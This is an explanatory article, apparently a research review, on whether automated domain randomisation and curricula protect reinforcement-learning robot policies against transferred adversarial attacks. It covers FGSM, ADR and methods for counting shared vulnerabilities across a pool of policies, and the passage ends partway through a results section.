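# Whether automated domain randomisation and curriculum learning protect reinforcement learning policies against transferred attacks

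## Policies, transferred attacks and varied training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to raise the score. This produces a *policy*, a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Policies play video games, drive simulated cars and keep legged robots upright. Most are neural networks, and like other neural networks they are vulnerable to small, carefully chosen disturbances, which can make a competent policy act badly. The same disturbance often works on other policies for the same task, including ones the attacker has never examined. A *transferred attack* is an attack built against one policy (the *source*) and used unchanged on another (the *target*).

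Engineers train many policies in deliberately varied simulations, mostly for reasons unrelated to attackers. A robot that has practised on slippery and rough ground, for example, copes better with a wet floor. Some methods widen the variation automatically as the policy improves, and others follow a schedule from easy to hard. The same variety might also leave fewer policies open to any one attack. Judging whether it does requires separating two things that are easily confused, how varied each policy's training was and how much the policies differ from one another.

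### A walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simplest of these policies serves as a running example. At each time step it receives 48 numbers: the velocity it should follow, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, the position and speed of twelve joints, and its previous joint targets. It outputs new joint targets, which a lower-level controller tracks. It receives no camera images or map of the ground.

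The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next, including things the policy has no reading of, such as the friction under a foot. An *action* is one set of joint targets. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action; in simulation a physics engine supplies it. After each step the policy earns a *reward* $r_t$, which is higher when the robot keeps to the commanded speed. The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole run,

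$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the network weights that give the highest return on average. In their formal account, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, keep the state apart from the *observation*, the part of it that reaches the policy. An attacker can tamper with either.

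### Ways to attack a trained policy

An *observation attack* leaves the robot and the ground alone and changes the numbers on their way to the policy. If $o_t$ is the true reading and $\delta_t$ the change, the policy acts on $o_t + \delta_t$ while the physics carries on from the true state. The attacker has to keep within a bound,

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

which means that no single reading may move by more than $\epsilon$. Without a bound the exercise would be pointless, since anyone free to write arbitrary sensor readings more or less controls the robot. Within one, careful choice matters a great deal. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) recorded an average return of about 4,620 for an undefended policy. Random noise with $\epsilon = 0.05$ brought that down to 4,480.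 The strongest attack within the same bound brought it down to 914.

The bound on an attack should also be realistic. Shi and colleagues let an attacker shift ANYmal's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, because they had measured errors of nearly that size during ordinary indoor walking. In simulation and on the physical robot, this shift combined with misleading velocity commands destabilised a much stronger policy that had been used in a DARPA underground robotics competition, but the attack failed when the shift was limited to 2 degrees.

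An attacker can instead disturb the robot's body or surroundings while leaving its sensor readings accurate. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained an adversary to push the foot of a simulated hopping robot. Shi and colleagues trained a network to push the body of a robot running their simple ANYmal policy, with at most 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and the robot fell every time. Four standard tests with random pushes in the same range produced no falls in 1,000 trials. People did little better than the random pushes. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each given five minutes to push the robot and override its steering with joysticks, three made it fall. An attacker can also combine different types of attack. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker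 that alters both a humanoid's readings and its actions. The attacker is penalised for each step on which it intervenes, so it learns to attack at the few moments when the robot is vulnerable.

The remaining route is a hostile opponent in a shared environment, known as an *adversarial policy*. It cannot edit the victim's inputs directly, but its movements change them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial policy lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and won 86%. When the experimenters replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning mainly by changing what the runner observed, rather than by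 physically blocking it.

### The one-step gradient attack

How does an attacker find a good $\delta$? The cheapest widely used answer is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried over to policies:

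$$\delta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_o J(\theta, o, a^*)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $a^*$ is the action to which it currently gives the highest probability. The loss $J$ is $-\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$, which grows as the probability of $a^*$ falls. For each input, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every input by the full distance $\epsilon$. This form suits policies that choose among a few actions. If the output is continuous, as with joint targets, the attacker can maximise the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the change.

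As an invented example, suppose the walking robot uses a weighted sum of four readings to decide which way to step to catch a stumble. It steps left if the sum is positive and right if it is negative. Policy A has weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.4) and the readings are (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the sum is 0.16 − 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.10 and the robot steps left. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, FGSM lowers each reading that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raises each that has a negative weight by the same amount. The readings become (0.14, 0.16, 0.04, 0.16) and the sum becomes −0.02, so the robot steps right.

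The sum fell by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, 0.06 × 2.0 = 0.12. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why tiny changes are enough in large networks, because the shift grows with the number of inputs while the bound on each change stays the same. With 48 inputs of the same average weight, $\epsilon = 0.005$ would produce the same 0.12. The game-playing policies of Huang and colleagues took in four 84-by-84 images at a time, or 28,224 numbers, and in many cases $\epsilon = 0.001$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut their scores by half or more. Random noise is much less effective because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

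A real network is only roughly linear, so later attacks usually take many small gradient steps and clip the result back inside the bound after each one.

### Why transfer matters

FGSM uses a gradient that is computed from the policy's weights, which an attacker rarely has for somebody else's robot. In a transferred attack, the attacker instead trains their own policy for the same task, computes the attack on that policy, and uses it against the target. Huang and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and network design but not its random starting weights. In the second, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but they still did significant damage in most games.

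By 2026, attackers needed fairly little. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated cars and drones without access to the target's weights or gradients, and without querying it while they built the attack. They trained a stand-in policy using 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour, which need not come from the target, and practice in a matching simulator. They then computed the perturbations on the stand-in. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation bound, their attack caused more safety violations than any rival attack with equally little access.

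Attacks don't always transfer between policies, and some transfer more easily in one direction than the other. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) found transfer between game-playing networks, and *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) found it between networks that detect computer intrusions. But *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reported pairs of policies for the same simulated robot where attacks transferred easily in one direction but seldom in the other.

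The second reason to care is scale. If a manufacturer ships a thousand robots with identical weights, an attack that works on one works on all of them, even if it can't transfer to a different policy. A less obvious danger is that separately trained policies, perhaps from competing firms, share a weakness that none of their makers has noticed. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a crop without genetic diversity, in which every plant has the same weakness, however hardy each one is. The paper therefore counts how many distinct attacks it takes to break a given share of a pool of models. Its experiments cover image classifiers and language models, but the same count makes sense for a *policy pool*, the set of policies over which one measures an attack's reach.

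### Domain randomisation and curricula

*Domain randomisation* means training in simulated environments whose properties the trainer draws at random. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, list the usual candidates: masses and shapes, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, colours, lighting and camera position. Most methods make a fresh draw at the start of each run and hold it until the run ends. If $\xi$ stands for one such draw and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the expected return in the environment it defines, training maximises

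$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right],$$

the average over the whole distribution $p(\xi)$. The purpose is to get a policy from simulation into reality. Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and a policy trained in only one version of it tends to exploit the errors. The practice is routine; *CoRe-MoE* (2026), a method for humanoid walking on mixed terrain, varies mass, friction, depth-sensor noise and commands, and adds periodic pushes. In *automated domain randomisation* (ADR), the ranges widen or narrow according to the policy's measured performance. Note that the formula contains an average. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, define robustness by the worst case in a permitted set, and the worst case is what an attacker looks for.

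A *curriculum* is a rule that sets the order or difficulty of training environments over time. The walking robot might start on flat ground, move to gentle slopes once it seldom falls, and reach stairs last. ADR is a curriculum because its ranges depend on progress, whereas plain domain randomisation with fixed ranges is not. A curriculum can also end with the same range that a fixed scheme uses from the start. Policies trained in these two ways would both have practised on everything from flat ground to stairs, so if one resisted transferred attacks better, the cause would have to be the order of practice or the share of time spent on each kind of ground.

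### Training breadth and difference between policies

*Training breadth* is the range of environments in which one policy trains. *Difference between policies* is how unlike one another the policies in a pool are, regardless of training breadth. If ten robots each practise across the full range of friction, from ten random starting points, their training is broad, but they may still end up walking in much the same way. They may end up quite unlike one another if each practises at a single, different friction value, even though their training is then narrow. Breadth could even reduce difference if only one style of walking works everywhere.

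Comparing policy A from the stumbling example with three more invented policies shows why this matters. All four receive the readings (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and correctly step left. The attacks use $\epsilon = 0.06$, and a policy fails if its sum is negative.

| Policy | Weights | Sum without attack | Sum under an attack built on itself | Sum under the attack built on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
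| B | 0.6, −0.3, 0.6, −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.8, 0.3, −0.7, −0.2 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A's attack works on B because B's weights have the same signs as A's. C is exactly as fragile as A under direct attack, but A's attack does nothing to it because the effects on C's output cancel out. D withstands the attack because it relies on a single reading, which leaves an attacker only one useful input to perturb. Broad training might produce policies like D by making the other readings too unreliable to use. A pool made up only of copies of D would withstand this attack despite having no diversity, but every copy would fail at once with $\epsilon$ above 0.2.

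Measuring robustness one model at a time does not distinguish a pool of As and Bs from a pool of As and Cs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered this problem in real networks when they further trained 20 varied handwritten-digit classifiers on labels from one shared teacher. The number of distinct attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, and they concluded that the success rate of attacks on single models is a poor guide to how many weaknesses the models in a pool share.

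No published experiment seems to have trained pools of policies with and without ADR or a curriculum and then counted how many policies in each pool one attack breaks, so the evidence has to come from studies designed to measure something else. That evidence bears on three views. The first is that varied training removes the weaknesses that policies share, turning As and Bs into Ds. The second is that policies keep those weaknesses however varied their training, because the weaknesses come from the task or from the way neural networks learn. The third is that protection depends on how much the policies differ from one another, so a pool is protected by its Cs, and varied training helps only if it happens to produce them.

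## How automated domain randomisation and curricula widen training

Choosing the ranges for domain randomisation by hand takes a lot of trial and error. The policy fails on the real robot if the ranges are too narrow, and it may learn nothing if they are too wide. Researchers at OpenAI had spent months tuning them for a robot hand that turns a block in its fingers. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADR to replace that tuning.

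### The ADR algorithm

ADR gives each property that it varies, such as friction or mass, a parameter $\lambda_i$ and a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. At the start, both ends of every range sit at a value that matches the real robot, so the policy trains in a single environment. From then on, about half of all runs are ordinary training runs, in which ADR draws each parameter uniformly from its range. The other half are boundary runs, which also train the policy but mainly test whether a range can grow. They work as follows:

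1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its range at random.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that value and draw all the others from their ranges.
3. Run the policy, count its successes, and store the count in a buffer that belongs to that end of that range.
4. Once the buffer holds 240 counts, take their average and empty the buffer.
5. If the average is 20 or more, move that end of the range outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

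On the block task, a success means turning the block to a requested orientation, and a run stops at 50 successes. ADR therefore widens a range long before the policy has mastered the task at the range's current limit. The test also averages performance over 240 runs, and only one parameter is certain to be at its limit in each. A policy can therefore pass while failing badly in some runs, or in the rare environment where several parameters are extreme at once.

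### ADR entropy

Akkaya and colleagues track how far the ranges have spread with a single number, *ADR entropy*. For $d$ parameters with independent uniform ranges, it is the average logarithm of the widths:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right).$$

The unit is nats per dimension, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose floor friction is the only parameter ADR varies, and the walking robot trains with friction between 0.90 and 1.10. The width is 0.20 and the entropy is log 0.20 = −1.609. ADR tests the upper end, and the average in the buffer exceeds the higher threshold. With a step of 0.05, the range widens to 0.90 to 1.15, so the width becomes 0.25 and the entropy rises to log 0.25 = −1.386. A failed test would have cut the range to 0.90 to 1.05 and the entropy to −1.897. If ADR also varied the robot's mass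 and left that range unchanged, the successful test would raise the entropy by half as much, 0.112 instead of 0.223, because the formula averages over parameters.

ADR entropy depends on the scale engineers choose for each parameter. OpenAI's ADR varied an exponent, multiplying the normal sliding friction by $e^{\lambda}$ and the normal cube size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, friction varies between 0.61 and 1.65 times normal, but size only between 0.93 and 1.08 times. Both ranges add the same amount to the entropy, so comparing entropies makes sense within one set-up but much less across different ones. ADR entropy also measures only how broad the training is, not how much policies differ.

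### ADR against fixed ranges

Akkaya and colleagues first tested how well policies for the block task carried over to the real hand. They compared a policy trained with fixed, hand-tuned randomisation ranges against three snapshots from a single ADR run and two ADR policies that trained for longer on more computers.

| Training | Time | ADR entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
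|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned fixed ranges | 13.8 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | extended | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | extended | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the hand-tuned ranges, which favoured the fixed-range policy. On the robot, the large ADR policy did about five times as well as the fixed-range policy after the same training time, although each robot average comes from only ten trials. The hand-tuned ranges were also out of date. An earlier policy trained on them averaged 18.8 successes in 2018 but only 4.0 when the researchers retested it, presumably because they had since changed the robot and the simulator.

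These results cannot separate the effect of breadth from the effect of training order. The large ADR policy trained on a wider range than the fixed-range policy, but its range also grew gradually, and the broader snapshots had trained for longer than the narrower ones. In a second experiment, the researchers froze the small, medium, large and XL ranges and trained a new policy from scratch on each. They trained a fifth policy with ADR, starting from no variation, and gave all the runs the same amount of time. Throughout training, they tested every policy in simulation on the hand-tuned ranges.

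In the learning curves published by Akkaya and colleagues, the ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and policies trained on wider fixed ranges took longer to learn. Their conclusion is about learning speed, and the slower policies might have caught up with more time. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, but they did not test this. An attacker faces the finished policy, so if ADR and a fixed range eventually produce equally good policies, faster learning gives no reason to expect different weaknesses.

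### Other ways to choose the environments

ADR changes the width of the ranges, whereas *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps them fixed and changes how often training visits each part. A second network learns to tell whether a recorded run comes from a standard reference environment or a randomised one. The sampler that proposes environments is rewarded when this network recognises a randomised run, so it learns to propose environments where the policy behaves unusually. These tend to be environments where the policy struggles. As the policy improves in them, its runs look more like those in the reference environment, and the sampler shifts to other environments.

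They demonstrated this on a game in which the policy lands a spacecraft whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make the task harder. A policy trained uniformly over the whole range failed with weak engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range. Active domain randomisation came close to the second policy without being given in advance which engine strengths were hard. The second policy trained on only a quarter of the range, so higher entropy doesn't guarantee a more capable policy, and the choice of environments within the range can matter more.

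Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turned the widening of ranges into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, DORAEMON, repeatedly replaces the current distribution of environments $\nu_{\text{old}}$ with the solution of

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta, \nu) \ge \alpha, \quad D_{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu_{\text{old}}) \le \kappa .$$

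Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the new distribution, this time without dividing by the number of parameters. $\mathcal{G}$ is the share of runs in which the policy with weights $\theta$ succeeds, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable share, one half in the experiments. The last condition limits how far the distribution can move in one update. To estimate $\mathcal{G}$ for an untried distribution, DORAEMON reweights existing runs. A run counts double if the new distribution would draw its environment twice as often. If the success rate falls below $\alpha$, the method first searches for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often, even if that means less variety.

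Tiboni and colleagues criticise ADR for wasting data. Each boundary run helps to adjust only one end of one range, whereas DORAEMON uses every run to adjust all the ranges at once. They compared the methods on a robot arm that pushes a box, with 17 varying parameters. Across the widest permitted ranges in simulation, DORAEMON's policies succeeded in 67% of runs and ADR's in 30%. The ten policies trained on those widest ranges from the start succeeded in 0.02%. In 30 trials per method on a physical arm, DORAEMON succeeded in 60%, ADR in 27% and training on the widest ranges from the start in 0%.

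This goes further than OpenAI's result about speed, because the fixed-range policies were still useless when training ended. DORAEMON also beat fixed ranges on six standard simulated tasks, even where its distribution eventually became as wide as theirs. Gradual widening can therefore affect a policy's skill after a realistic amount of training. However, performance declined late in training on two of the six tasks, probably because the distribution had widened to include environments that were very hard or impossible.

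When a boundary test fails, ADR narrows the range but keeps the policy's current weights, even if training near the edge has made the policy worse. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trains four-legged robots, saves a copy of the policy whenever a wider range succeeds and returns to that copy after a failure. It sorts the physical properties into seven groups, such as motor strength, mass and ground contact, and widens one group at a time. To pass, the policy must complete at least 85% of a full run on average in the new range and follow commands closely enough. In the old range, it must also do nearly as well as the saved copy. After a failure, HORIZON tries a range 40% of the way from the last success to the failed attempt. For example, if the robot passed at 1.5 times its normal mass but failed at 2.5 times, the next attempt would be at 1.9 times.

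Without the return to a saved copy, the policy could not reliably keep the robot upright in the hardest ranges. Training on those ranges from the start also failed. More surprisingly, adding more kinds of variation to training made the policy worse at handling all of them together. When Bai and colleagues shifted all seven groups of properties at once, beyond realistic conditions, a policy trained on four groups succeeded in 36.8% of runs and one trained on all seven in 28.1%. This comparison somewhat favours the four-group policy, because they had chosen the four with help from the same family of tests. The seven-group policy did better when only ground contact, inertia or the starting position changed. HORIZON also beat a method labelled ADR, which scored 14.7%, but the citation is to active domain randomisation, so the figure shouldn't count against OpenAI's algorithm.

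### Switching randomisation and the curriculum off separately

The simplest curriculum ignores the policy's performance and widens the ranges on a timetable. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used one to train a motorised cart to swing a hanging pendulum upright. If $m$ is the final margin around each parameter's normal value and $K$ the length of the curriculum in episodes, the margin in episode $k$ is

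$$m_k = m \cdot \min(1, k/K).$$

With $m$ = 10% and $K$ = 100, for example, the fiftieth episode draws each parameter from within 5% of its normal value.

Xu and Tran trained some policies with both randomisation and the curriculum, some with randomisation at full width from the start, and some with neither. The curriculum requires randomisation because it works by widening the randomisation range. They then added different amounts of noise and counted how many of 100 simulated runs brought the pendulum near upright.

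| Parameters varied | Training | No noise | Moderate noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by 10%, over 100 episodes | Randomisation and curriculum | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| | Randomisation only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | Neither | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Four, by 10%, over 500 episodes | Randomisation and curriculum | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| | Randomisation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Neither | 100 | 100 | 82 |

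In the four-parameter comparison, randomisation without a curriculum stopped the policy from learning the task at all. The zero under severe noise in the other comparison is doubtful, since Xu and Tran also list an average time of 2.88 seconds for those runs to reach the upright position. Using both techniques instead of neither improved the result by only five or six runs in 100, which could easily be chance, and each row describes a single trained policy.

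Only one policy could swing up the pendulum in the physical experiment. It had trained with a curriculum and with variation of up to 5% in three motor parameters. The researchers chose these three after measuring how strongly each parameter affects the motion. Policies trained with wider variation, variation in more parameters, or no variation all failed on the hardware. The training script did not let the researchers switch off the curriculum for this case, so the experiment doesn't show whether the successful policy needed it.

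Together with the results from DORAEMON and HORIZON, this is reasonable evidence that a curriculum helps when full randomisation would otherwise prevent learning. These experiments all measured whether policies could perform their tasks in unfamiliar or noisy conditions, and none of them tested policies under attack.

### What varies and what stays the same

Most of the variation in this work is in dynamics, meaning how the robot and its surroundings move. By the end of OpenAI's ADR training on the block task, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the mass of the block from 23 to 179 grams. ADR also varied motor delays, joint limits and the stiffness of the hand's tendons, and it added disturbances from networks with random weights. HORIZON also varied the robot's body, training on many generated four-legged designs. Curricula that use trained opponents or deliberate attacks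 are a separate family of methods.

Appearance matters when a system uses cameras. In OpenAI's system, a separate network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and the policy never received an image. The researchers varied the lighting, colours and camera angles while training that network. This variation raised its average error in estimating the cube's orientation from 4 to 7 degrees in simulation, but reduced it from 129 to 8 degrees on real images. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, instead trained policies that use images directly. They varied the scene and the camera's viewpoint, increasing the variation on an exponential schedule because too much early on can make training diverge.

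Some methods also vary sensor noise. For the Rubik's cube policy, ADR controlled two kinds of random error in the sensor readings. One stayed constant for a whole run, like the error from a badly calibrated sensor, and the other changed at every step. Both affect the same readings that an observation attack changes, but the changes they make are random.

The rest of the training set-up usually stays the same. Mehta and colleagues define domain randomisation as leaving the reward and discount factor unchanged, and Tiboni and colleagues formally define all environments as sharing the same states, actions and reward. The task, network design and learning algorithm normally don't change during training either. For example, OpenAI's large ADR policy and the fixed-range policy it was compared with differed only in their training environments.

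These methods therefore don't deliberately make policies differ from one another, though differences could still arise by chance. ADR widens its ranges according to how the policy being trained performs, so separate runs can widen them differently. Tiboni and colleagues found that the entropy ADR reached varied considerably between random starting points, but they did not measure whether the resulting policies also behaved differently.

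The expense of training may, however, lead developers to build new policies from old ones. OpenAI's Rubik's cube training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the researchers usually continued from an earlier policy instead of starting again. When they wanted a new network design, they trained the new network to imitate the old one's actions. Learning from a shared teacher made Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' pool of digit classifiers easier to break. If the same holds for policies, a company that builds each new policy by copying the last could end up with a pool of broadly trained policies that all fail to the same attack.

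## How to count the policies that an attack breaks

Testing whether a pool built by copying fails all at once requires attacking every policy in it and recording which ones break. The simplest record is a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each source policy and a column for each target policy. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, show how well a *tailored* attack works, and the other cells show how well transferred attacks work.

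Here is the matrix for the four invented policies from the stumbling example, with $\epsilon = 0.06$:

| Attack built on | A | B | C | D | Share of pool broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails | – | – | 50% |
| B | fails | fails | – | – | 50% |
| C | – | – | fails | – | 25% |
| D | – | – | – | – | 0% |

If $T_{jk}$ is 1 when the attack built on policy $j$ breaks policy $k$ and 0 otherwise, the share of a pool of $M$ policies that this attack breaks is

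$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} T_{jk},$$

and the average over all four rows is 31%. That average is a little flattering. D lowers it by resisting attacks, but also by being a poor source, since an attack built on D changes only one reading. An attacker who can choose the source will choose A or B, so the best row is worth reporting along with the average.

In experiments, each cell is usually a rate over many runs. It can also be the share of its score that the target loses, as in the benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026), which compares attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. A matrix can also show that attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. For a simulated hopping robot, *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* found that 98% of the dangerous states discovered for one policy were also dangerous for a second, but only 13%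 in the other direction.

The diagonal of that matrix is 100% by construction, because the researchers transferred only attacks that had already worked on the source policy. This is a reasonable way to study overlap, but it hides how hard each source policy was to attack.

### Sturdier policies with the same overlap

Suppose tailored attacks on a pool of ten policies succeed 90% of the time and transferred ones 45%. After varied training, the figures are 60% and 30%. (All these numbers are invented.)

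| | Tailored | Transferred | Transferred ÷ tailored | Average share of the pool that one attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 45% | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| After | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 33% |

The training has helped, since one attack now breaks about three policies instead of five. But the ratio hasn't changed, so an attack that works on its source is as likely as before to work on another policy too. The policies have only become individually harder to break, though someone who looked only at the falling transfer rate might conclude that they now had different weaknesses.

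Something similar can happen to real defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that optimising several defences for similar robust behaviour can leave them with similar weaknesses, so that an attack built on one transfers to the others.

If the attack is strong enough to break everything, both rates reach 100% and the ratio is 1, whatever the policies are like. The ratio also counts failures unrelated to a shared weakness, since a shaky policy may fail under random noise of the same size as the attack. Suppose noise alone causes failures in 20% of runs before the varied training and 5% after it. Subtracting those failures from both rates gives a ratio of 25/70, or 0.36, before and 25/55, or 0.45, after, so the overlap would have grown. This correction is important because varied training is good at producing policies that tolerate noise.

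### Systemic adversarial robustness

An average over single attacks also doesn't show how many policies an attacker can break by combining attacks. Take two pools of six policies, numbered 1 to 6. In pool X, the available attacks break {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. In pool Y, they break {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6}. Every attack breaks half its pool, so the average share is 50% in both, but an attacker needs two attacks to break all of pool X and four to break all of pool Y.

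*Systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR), which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced, captures this difference. Let $C(v)$ be the set of policies that attack $v$ breaks, and $c$ the share of the pool that the attacker wants to break. Then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_c = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\left\{\,|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{v \in V} C(v)\Big| \ge cM \right\},$$

where $V$ ranges over all sets of permitted attacks. A low value means that a few attacks go a long way. For breaking everything, SAR is 2/6 in pool X and 4/6 in pool Y. For breaking half the pool it is 1/6 in both, and even for two-thirds it is 2/6 in both. The pools differ only at higher values of $c$, so a single value of SAR can conceal a good deal and the whole curve is more informative.

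If no set of attacks can break the required share of policies, SAR is 1 by definition. In the pool of A, B, C and D, no attack with $\epsilon = 0.06$ breaks D, so SAR for the whole pool is 1. Four fragile policies that each needed a different attack would also score 1. SAR therefore has to be read alongside the success rate of tailored attacks, which would be low for policies like D and high for fragile policies with different weaknesses.

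Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define SAR for a single input, such as one image, and average the results over many inputs. Applying it to policies requires deciding when a policy is broken and what counts as one attack. A walking robot makes thousands of choices in a run and may fall by bad luck, so the experimenter needs a rule such as "a policy is broken if it falls in more than half of 100 runs". A trained attacker might identify the policy from the robot's movements and apply a disturbance suited to it. If that counts as one attack, SAR could be as low as $1/M$ even for policies with nothing in common. Counting each fixed disturbance, identical for every target, as one attack avoids this problem.

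### Estimating SAR

Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the *set-cover problem*, in which one tries to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. No known method solves large cases both exactly and quickly. There is also a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody has a complete list of the attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure that searches for attacks as it goes:

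1. Search for one attack that breaks as many of the unbroken models as possible.
2. Keep the attack and cross off every model it breaks.
3. If it breaks none, attack a single model instead. If that also fails, set the model aside as unbreakable by this method.
4. Repeat until the required share of the pool is broken or no models are left to try.
5. Divide the number of attacks kept by the size of the pool. If they fall short of the required share, return 1.

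The greedy procedure can choose more attacks than necessary. Suppose pool X also contains a third attack that breaks policies {2, 3, 4, 5}. The procedure chooses this attack first because it breaks the most policies, and then needs both of the original attacks to break policies 1 and 6. It chooses three attacks in total, although the original two would be enough.

The waste has a limit. Let $k^*$ be the smallest possible number of attacks, $\hat{k}$ the number that the procedure uses, and $\tau$ the number of models it has to break. Suppose every search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best attack would break at that point. If $r$ models are still needed, the best $k^*$ attacks could break them between them, so at least one of those attacks breaks $r/k^*$ or more. The attack that the search finds breaks at least $\alpha r/k^*$. The number still needed therefore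 shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \alpha/k^*$ each time, which leads to

$$k^* \le \hat{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*.$$

Breaking 85% of 20 models means breaking 17, so $\tau$ is 17. The procedure then uses at most 3.8 times as many attacks as necessary if every search finds the best attack, and at most 6.7 times as many if the searches are half as good. In practice nobody knows $\alpha$, because measuring it would require knowing the best attack, so the formula can't guarantee the accuracy of any particular estimate.

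The estimate is never below the true value, and a weak search raises it. A poor attack can therefore make a pool of policies look more robust, and its weaknesses more scattered, than they are.

In the stumbling example, a single attack with $\epsilon = 0.08$ can break both policy A and policy C. It lowers the first reading by 0.08 and raises the other three by 0.08, which brings both sums from 0.10 to −0.012. Each policy's tailored attack breaks that policy but not the other, so a reader of the transfer matrix alone would conclude that an attacker needs two attacks. An attacker will find the shared attack by searching against both policies together, but never by building on one policy at a time. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, no single attack breaks both policies, so the attacker needs two.

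### Results for image classifiers and language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first measured SAR on three pools, each of 20 networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the low-diversity pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The medium-diversity pool kept the same design, with one hidden layer of 256 units, but each network was trained on a different sample of the data, with random shifts and distortions of the images, and the settings of the training algorithm also varied. The high-diversity pool also varied the architecture, with 12 ordinary convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, four unusual ones and four of the simpler kind. The pools had average accuracies of 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%, respectively.

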